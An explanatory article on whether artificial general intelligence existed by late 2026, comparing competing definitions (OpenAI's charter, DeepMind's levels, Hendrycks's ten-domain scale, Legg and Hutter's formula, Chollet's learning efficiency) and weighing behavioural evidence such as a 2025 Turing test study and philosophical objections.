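# Whether artificial general intelligence already exists, and what the history of technology suggests about who has it

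## What the question asks and how it arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's. People have used the term since the 1990s, mostly for a future technology. In 2026, several academics and technology executives said AGI had arrived, and other researchers said it had not. They disagree partly about what AI systems can do and partly, perhaps mostly, about what the term means.

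### Models, agents and the word "general"

Nearly all the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that take in text and predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train a model by feeding it an enormous quantity of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. To produce an answer, the software adds the predicted word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Good predictions require a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. To complete the sentence "the capital of Mongolia is" correctly, for example, a model must have learned that the capital is Ulaanbaatar.

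Developers turn a model into an agent by putting it inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. The harness carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. In a video demonstration of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling errands such as booking a tennis court, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, though he knew of no public instructions for doing so. The agent went through the code of the keyboard's two control apps, learned from it how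 to change the keys' colours, and wrote six games, as he recounts in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

The word "general" came into use as a complaint that researchers had, for decades, made much more progress on machines for specific tasks, such as chess or medical diagnosis, than on anything like human intelligence. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* traces the term to this contrast. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd rates systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was strong but narrow, while GPT-2, an early language model, was perhaps general but weak. Both scales are continuous, so neither has a natural point at which a system becomes an AGI. Most definitions set the threshold at the human level, which requires specifying which humans and which tasks.

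Superintelligence, unlike AGI, means AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field. People have lately blurred the two terms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence or something like consciousness.

### A short chronology

- 1950: Alan Turing published the imitation game, which most people now call the Turing test. A judge converses unseen with a machine and a person and has to pick out the machine, as Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* describes it.
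- About 1997: A draft paper from the University of Maryland, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, contained the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence".
- 2007: The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind.
- 2018: OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI by economically valuable work.
- 2023: Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, of Stanford University, argued in an essay that AGI was already here.
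- 2024: Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two later versions of it were already a form of AGI, as Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI*.
- 2026: A comment in the journal *Nature* argued that current systems already show general intelligence.
- 2026: Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, suggested that some commercial models had reached a kind of AGI, and compared Claude's coding to that of the company's top engineers.
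- 3 September 2026: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.
- 6 September 2026: Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, by the dating of 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.
- 22 November 2026: Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived.

Few of these people said what standard they were using. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. Shortly before the Astra launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, and 吴 reports that he came close to dismissing it as marketing. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that it was more of a "mission concept", according to a news report that appears in Siegler's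 *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Goertzel, who did more than most to spread the term, has been using Astra and is not persuaded that it is AGI. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do on his own.

The November claim came out of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted all the steps, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* cautioned that nobody should call the proof confirmed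 yet, although it had passed extensive automated checks by 25 November.

Musk made his claim in reply to a post about the hypothesis. He named no model and offered no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that there is still no car that can drive itself in all conditions, a task that most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints his reply in full. LeCun's objection is about breadth, and the proof is weak evidence of breadth even if it stands, because it shows how capable a system can be in one field. A pocket calculator, Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow. Understanding AI raises the same possibility that models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics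 and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Other leaders of AI companies were more careful in late November and early December. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" (News, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August, said that developing AGI was still the laboratory's guiding ambition (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). On 1 December Altman promised that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) records no claim from him that AGI had arrived. No AI company seems to have formally declared AGI by early December 2026. The model at the centre of the September argument is no longer the newest. The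 newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.

### Three questions, and three ways of having a system

"Does AGI already exist, and who has it?" combines three questions: whether any system meets a stated criterion for AGI, whether anyone would recognise a system that did, and who has it.

People could agree on the answer to one of these questions and still disagree about the others. Stating a criterion does not provide a way to check it, and AGI Society notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. A system might therefore meet a reasonable criterion without anyone having run the right test, or a poor harness might make a strong model look weak. It is just as easy to mistake a high score on one famous test for general ability.

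The word "has" needs the same care, because an actor can possess an AI system in three quite different senses.

One is the ability to build it, which takes researchers, data, money and a very large number of chips. OpenAI says it trained Astra at a site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Few organisations could train a system on that scale.

Another way to have AGI is to hold the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without knowing how to make it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A thief who copied an unpublished model's files would also hold its weights.

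Most people can use a model only through a service. They send requests over the internet, the provider's computers run the model, and the provider decides what it will do and for whom. OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised that paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers would get access in the following days. It kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. So two customers of the same company may have access to different capabilities, even when they use a model with the same name.

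Mollick is a good example of someone who can only use an AI system. He worked with Fable 5.2 before its public launch and, among other things, had it choose a research question, find public data and write a 182-page paper on company registration fees, which took less than an hour of his own time. He thinks the paper is close to a real contribution, though not publishable as it stands. But he could not have built Fable, and he has no copy of its weights. If Anthropic closed his account, he would still have the paper but could no longer use Fable.

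His early access also shows that some existing models are not yet public. Every developer has a release gap, a period when it can use a model that the public cannot.

### Why the answers depend on one another

Who has AGI depends largely on where one sets the bar. Agüera y Arcas sets it low. He thinks that generality arrived with language, and that even the first, barely articulate language models were general. If he is right, everyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model has the weights of an AGI, and a great many others use one through a service, so there would be little point in asking who has it in secret.

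Mollick uses a stricter standard, an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer, though he says this leaves out most actual jobs. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. By that standard, the only candidates for having AGI are the handful of companies that can build frontier models, and it starts to matter which of them is a few months ahead.

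OpenAI's charter defines AGI even more strictly, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Todd takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job, and he considered the test clearly unmet. He was writing before Astra came out, so his verdict needs rechecking against newer models, but under a definition this strict, either nobody has AGI or somebody has it and is keeping it secret.

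The bar for AGI has mattered in contracts too. According to Fletcher and Khan, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI prevented Microsoft from benefiting from any AGI that OpenAI produced. Under such a clause, declaring a model to be AGI would change who may profit from it without any change to the model itself. Fletcher and Khan suspect that the arrangement rewarded delay and vagueness. OpenAI's president, Brockman, said in September that the term no longer triggers anything in the contract, which may be one reason he could use it so freely.

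A popular inference is that some government or company must already have AGI in secret. The reasoning is that secret programmes run years ahead of the technology the public can see, as the wartime project to build the atomic bomb did, and that public AI is so close to AGI that executives argue about whether it has arrived. A secret programme a few years ahead would therefore already have reached AGI.

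This reasoning compares two lengths of time. The hidden lead, *L*, is how far the best secret system is ahead of the best public one, and the remaining distance, *D*, is how long public systems still need to reach AGI. If *L* is at least as long as *D*, someone has AGI in secret. If it is shorter, nobody does. *D* depends on the definition of AGI. With a low enough bar, *D* is zero, and the secret holder has nothing that the public lacks. With a demanding one, *D* could be many years, and *L* would have to be at least that long. *L* depends on what laboratories and governments have built, and it is not always zero. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model like that gives its developer a lead, though we cannot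 tell from the disclosure alone how long such a lead lasts.

The worry about hidden leads dates back to the first known use of "artificial general intelligence", in the paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper is about arms races, and it lists fear of a competitor's secret work among the things that could overwhelm diplomacy and arms control. Its forecast is about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. On this forecast, a country that spent whatever it took to get there first would have "at most a few years" before a rival had the same technology. The reason given is that arriving early is so expensive that even a huge budget buys only a short lead, and countries that spend much less may not be far behind.

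## Definitions of AGI and what each requires

Mark Gubrud first defined AGI in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) objects to the comparison with the brain, because modern language models perform well without learning as humans do. It also doesn't require consciousness for AGI, because scientists have no agreed way to measure it.

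Most current definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do. Each specifies four things: the ability it measures, the humans it uses for comparison, the tasks it covers and the autonomy it requires. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Changing one of the four can change whether a system counts as AGI.

### Outperforming humans at paid work

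OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The charter doesn't specify which humans, but the sensible comparison for paid work is with people who do the job for a living. Employers rarely hire people at random, as Todd points out, so beating a randomly chosen adult at accountancy would mean little.

"Most" is harder to define. It could be measured by occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and a system that did all desk work but no physical work might pass by one measure and fail by another. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But OpenAI wrote the definition in 2018, so the closure is weak evidence of what it meant.

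The words "highly autonomous" add a separate condition. A system that outperforms accountants only when an accountant approves each step does not meet it.

Morris and colleagues object to measuring AGI by economic value for two reasons. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and laws or customs might keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. They would accept a demonstration that the system can do the work, whereas anyone who counts the jobs AI has actually taken over has to wait until lawmakers and employers let AI do them.

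Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a narrower economic test for what he calls "artificial capable intelligence". An AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. The test would be much easier to score than the charter's criterion, but it covers only one kind of success. Morris and colleagues also worry that aiming only for profit could encourage unwanted behaviour.

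### Grades of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prefer a ladder to a single threshold. They rate a system separately on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do. Performance has five grades above "no AI":

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so as good as the middling practitioner.
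- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Exceptional:** at least the 99th percentile. An earlier version of the paper called this grade Virtuoso.
- **Superhuman:** better than every human.

At the Competent level and above, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of literate adults. This standard is much higher than "better than most people", because most people are very bad at most specialised tasks.

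Morris and colleagues require a general system to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They treat physical ability as a bonus. They do not list the tasks, and they hesitate to say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but short of 100%, because individual people are inconsistent too and still count as generally intelligent.

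The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and found no public system at the next level, Competent. It also placed other people's definitions on its scale. It put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, that AGI was already here in 2023, at Emerging. It put the definition in OpenAI's charter at the 99th percentile, although the charter contains no such number. So one person may use "AGI" to mean a system slightly better than an unskilled worker, while another means one as good as the top 1% of professionals.

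Autonomy has a separate scale, on which an AI can serve as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, or a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher settings possible, but people choose which one to use, and an Expert AGI is still an Expert AGI if its owners limit its autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores families of AGI definitions, credits the ladder for making this distinction explicit. It marks the ladder down because it has no set procedure for revising the levels, and because the choice of tests and the certification of results remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

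### Typical people and well-educated adults

Shane Legg, who helped develop the ladder, had earlier described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. "Cognitive" excludes physical work, and the definition does not mention autonomy. The comparison is only with ordinary people, but on a strict reading a system falls short if it fails a single ordinary task, as would a machine that proves theorems but can't follow the plot of a film.

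Morris and colleagues put Legg's bar at the Competent level, which seems to me a slightly different bar.

A typical adult cannot program, so a machine could do everything that people typically do and still fall short of the median programmer, and so miss the Competent grade on skilled tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, requires more than Legg does. In the wording Todd quotes, an AGI is "at least as good as humans at nearly all of the cognitive things" they do.

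Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, stresses flexibility and reliability, and has proposed five tasks for a machine: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. The proof task resembles the work behind November's Riemann announcement, and the cooking task needs a robot. Morris and colleagues think failing some of the tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would show that it is.

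Marcus is also among the many authors of the most detailed definition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. It gives ten domains:

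- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and AGI means 100%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

Each domain's score is capped, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory. The mathematics domain covers arithmetic through calculus, so a system that settles a famous conjecture scores no higher in it than one that can do a good undergraduate's homework. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and they say they are measuring human-level AI, not predicting its effect on the economy. Their definition tests planning but does not require autonomy.

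A theory of human minds may be an odd basis for judging a machine. A deaf professor would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Todd worries, conversely, that a machine might score 100% and still not be AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to test.

It also matters whether one grades the model alone or with its harness. A harness that saves notes can partly substitute for lasting memory, and Todd expects it would raise a model's memory score. But he rejects the claim that a model is already an AGI and only lacks the right software around it, arguing that nobody has the AGI if nobody has built that software.

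### A formula without humans in it

Legg also worked on a definition that drops the human comparison altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote the idea as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

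The symbols have the following meanings:

- **π** is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- **μ** is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, which are numbers that show how well the agent is doing.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
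- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- **Σ** means that one adds up the weighted rewards from all the environments.
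- **Υ** is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The player is π and the rest of the game is μ. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

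The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but the correct answer on an intelligence test is 10. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that make the simple guess do better on average.

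This produces a sensible ranking in easy cases. Deep Blue would score very low, because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, mainly because of K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for something would require running every shorter program to see what it produces. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, a limit known as the halting problem. The set E is also infinite, so a tester could only try a sample of it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition that cannot evaluate real agents directly.

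Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a quantity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. They don't mind that K itself is not computable, and they compare the problem to defining randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept cleanly and then look for better tests.

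That is a good defence of the formula as a definition of intelligence. It is less help with AGI, because the formula gives a degree of intelligence but no threshold. The obvious threshold would be the human score, but Legg and Hutter do not know it. They suspect it might not be very high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

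### Learning instead of knowing

Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. The AI researcher François Chollet built his definition around this kind of difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026).

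Chollet's measure accounts for three things besides skill. Priors are what the system had built in at the start, experience is the practice it has had, and generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the new problems differ from the practised ones. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new card game, one after ten million practice games and the other after twenty games. On Chollet's view, the second is far more intelligent, provided that nobody built the strategy into it.

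A high score on a test of skill is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence unless we know what the system trained on. This is a serious problem with language models, because outsiders seldom know exactly what was in the training text. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around unfamiliar puzzles to try to avoid it.

The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan defines AGI as an AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. His definition keeps the comparison with humans and, like Chollet's, requires the ability to acquire skills rather than already having them.

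### The case that no definition works

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no definite meaning. Abilities vary with the individual, culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has fixed which tasks count, how to combine a person's abilities into one level, or what resources the person may use. On resources, one reader of Todd's essay objected that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and that mathematical software adds another large gain. A definition would therefore have to specify which of these three levels a machine must beat. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open and suspect that the answer depends on the task.

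Majumdar argues that the idea of AGI fails even without the comparison to humans. If an AGI must solve every problem, it is impossible, because some problems can't be solved by any algorithm. If it only has to solve certain kinds of problems, then the definition depends entirely on which kinds are chosen, and the word "general" adds nothing.

His remedy is to define AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that says how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. He derives from this that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, and that no computable procedure can certify all the systems that qualify and only those.

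These results are narrower than they may sound. If AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, then specifying them defines it. The certification result rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible system, but anyone can still test a particular system on a large sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds. Majumdar's argument is strongest against people who announce AGI without any specification, as Brockman and Huang did in September.

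Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, object to the word "general". They argue that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, yet ordinary computers beat him easily. On this view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

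Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of those, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both points can be true, but almost everyone who asks whether a machine is an AGI wants to know whether it can do what people do, not whether it can solve every possible problem. Carlsen's losses to computers have no bearing on that question.

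Goldfeder and colleagues also reject definitions like Legg and Hutter's as unachievable. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method is best on every problem. Legg and Hutter had already answered this in 2007 by pointing out that the theorem applies when all environments count equally, whereas their formula gives simple ones more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. This argument is stronger, but it shows only that no real machine can reach the top of the scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

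In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's idea, though they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. They admit they have not defined "useful". And since the system has to exceed humans, somebody still has to decide which humans, with what tools. Majumdar's objection applies to their proposal as much as to definitions of AGI.

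### Clear cases without a sharp edge

A natural reply is that most useful concepts have vague boundaries. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, yet some men are plainly bald and others plainly are not. Todd's two continuous scales are similar. Any exact cut-off on them is arbitrary, but he considers the human level a natural place to draw the line. Deep Blue is clearly below that line, and a system that did every cognitive task as well as the best professionals, for months at a time and without help, would clearly be above it.

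The reply refutes the claim that "AGI" is meaningless, but it does much less to settle the dispute of 2026, which is about systems somewhere between those two cases. AGI is also a messier concept than baldness, which depends mainly on how much hair a man has. People who disagree about AGI often disagree about which abilities to count, so a system can easily meet one definition and fall well short of another.

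### One system, several verdicts

Quill is a hypothetical system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults on written work lasting up to a day, including programming and legal analysis. It handles images and speech about as well as an educated person. After a week, it has lost most of what anyone told it. Someone has to check on it every few hours, or it drifts from the assignment. In this example, everyone agrees on these facts.

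| Definition | Comparison | Tasks | Autonomy | Is Quill an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | None fixed | A wide range | Not required | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Graded separately | Emerging AGI, probably not Competent |
| Legg | People in general | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | Not mentioned | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Not required | No |
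| OpenAI's charter | Humans, presumably in the job | Most economically valuable work | Required | No |
| Legg and Hutter | None | All computable environments | Not graded | No verdict, only a degree |
| Chollet | Humans, as a benchmark | A stated scope of tasks | Not graded | Unknown |

Quill fails the three tests for different reasons. It fails Legg's because it can't remember what it heard last week, as ordinary people can. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, it loses most of the 10% for storing long-term memories, so it would score little above 90% even with full marks everywhere else. It fails the charter's test because it needs a supervisor, however good its work is.

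Quill might or might not qualify as AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition. It is an expert at many tasks, but it cannot keep a new skill for long, and they consider learning new skills essential to generality. Quill might still reach the Competent level if only a few tasks on the eventual list lasted more than a day. Chollet's criterion can't be applied because the description covers what Quill can do but not how much training it needed.

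If engineers gave Quill a reliable memory and changed nothing else, it could reach 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and become an AGI by their definition. It would still fail the charter's definition because it would need a supervisor. If the engineers instead fixed the drifting and left the memory as it was, Quill might satisfy the charter, provided that someone who forgets each week can do most paid work, but it would still score below 100% on the scale.

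## The argument that behaviour already shows general intelligence

In the Quill example everyone agreed on what the system could do, but people have to infer a real system's abilities from its behaviour. In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the behaviour of current models is already enough to infer general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, and his co-authors Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work on machine learning, linguistics and the ethics of data.

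They start from a loose definition, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. They don't look for an exact threshold, because they think people can recognise clear cases without one: humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators lack it. Nor do they ask a general intelligence to be perfect, to master every field, to work the way a brain does or to surpass people. Their argument, which Johnson sets out for the University of California and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes in part, has roughly five steps:

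1. People credit one another with general intelligence because of how they behave. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head before deciding that she understands her work.
2. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
3. The evidence comes in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve.
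4. Frontier models already meet the first two tiers, which is more than anyone demands of a neighbour before calling him intelligent.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of this performance, and it would be biased to deny a machine what the same behaviour earns a person.

The fifth step is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a particular rash, a fever and a cough may infer measles because no other illness explains all of them as well. Such an inference is weaker when a rival explanation is nearly as good, and if another illness explained the symptoms equally well, the doctor would need another test.

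Chen and colleagues did not claim that AI had reached the third tier. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might belong there if it is correct, although a mathematician produced it together with Claude.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made an earlier version of this argument in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of that year to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was slow and unreliable but general. They found the models general in five ways: the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the kinds of data they handle (text, images, sound), the languages they use, and what they called instructability, the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up term for opposites with the same number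 of letters.

### The Turing test in 2025

The first tier takes its name from the Turing test, and there is good experimental evidence that a model can pass it. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. (Benjamin Bergen is a different person from the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* comment.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human. They analysed 1,023 games, and the median game had eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

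| System | Persona prompt? | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the actual human. Random guessing would have produced 50%. The test also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak impostor. They mostly could, although some chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

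The persona prompt told the model to act like a rather introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. It also told the model to use some slang, leave out full stops, mostly answer in fewer than five words and not pretend to know much. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 still had instructions to pass as human and background information such as recent news. It won 42% of its games against Prolific workers, which is not significantly worse than chance, but only 28% against the students.

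This is weak evidence of intelligence, and Jones and Bergen themselves call the test a measure of humanlikeness. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, they were unusually likely to be right. So GPT-4.5 had to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers to win. Its 36% win rate without the persona is no evidence that it was unintelligent, since it may just have sounded too well informed.

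*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's letter to *Nature*, objects that chatbots have passed such tests by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the model has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. I don't find that fully convincing, because a real student who writes in complete sentences could easily lose to a machine that leaves out its full stops, and the reasons interrogators gave were most often about linguistic style. Chen and colleagues' argument therefore has to depend mainly on the expert tier.

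### The look-up table and the imitation fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A machine could handle any typed conversation just by looking up replies in a table that listed every possible conversation up to a given point, with a sensible thing to say next beside each one. Maudlin says that nobody would call the machine intelligent, only its programmers.

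The usual reply is that such a table would be too large to exist. In Jones and Bergen's games, a message could be up to 300 characters long. Even with an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10^443 possible messages of that length, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin answers that the size does not matter, because the example only has to show that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour. He adds that language models prove that such a system need not be bigger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

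The lookup-table example refutes the definition of intelligence as giving good answers. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) likewise separates what it would be for a machine to have intelligence from how anyone could tell. The example is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, since that inference doesn't require certainty, just as a rash and a fever can point to measles without guaranteeing it. The table would be a serious rival explanation only if it were a plausible account of how some actual machine works, and it isn't plausible because it would need more entries than there are atoms.

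Maudlin's other point is better. A shopper who glances at an apple in a grocer's can safely conclude it grew on a tree. If she learns that people have spent years developing imitation fruit, and that this shop may stock it, a glance is no longer enough. Language models did not grow up or go to school, and large teams of engineers built them. Maudlin thinks these facts are evidence like any other, so considering them is not a bias against machines. He seems clearly right about that, which weakens the charge of a double standard in the fifth step.

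Salvaggio (2026) makes a related objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Developers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so he considers it circular to treat those signs as proof of thought.

The difference between imitating an ability and having it matters more for some tasks than for others. Fluent, sympathetic conversation is easy to fake, but Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Similarly, it would be odd to call an apple an imitation if it tasted right, nourished people and grew into a tree when planted.

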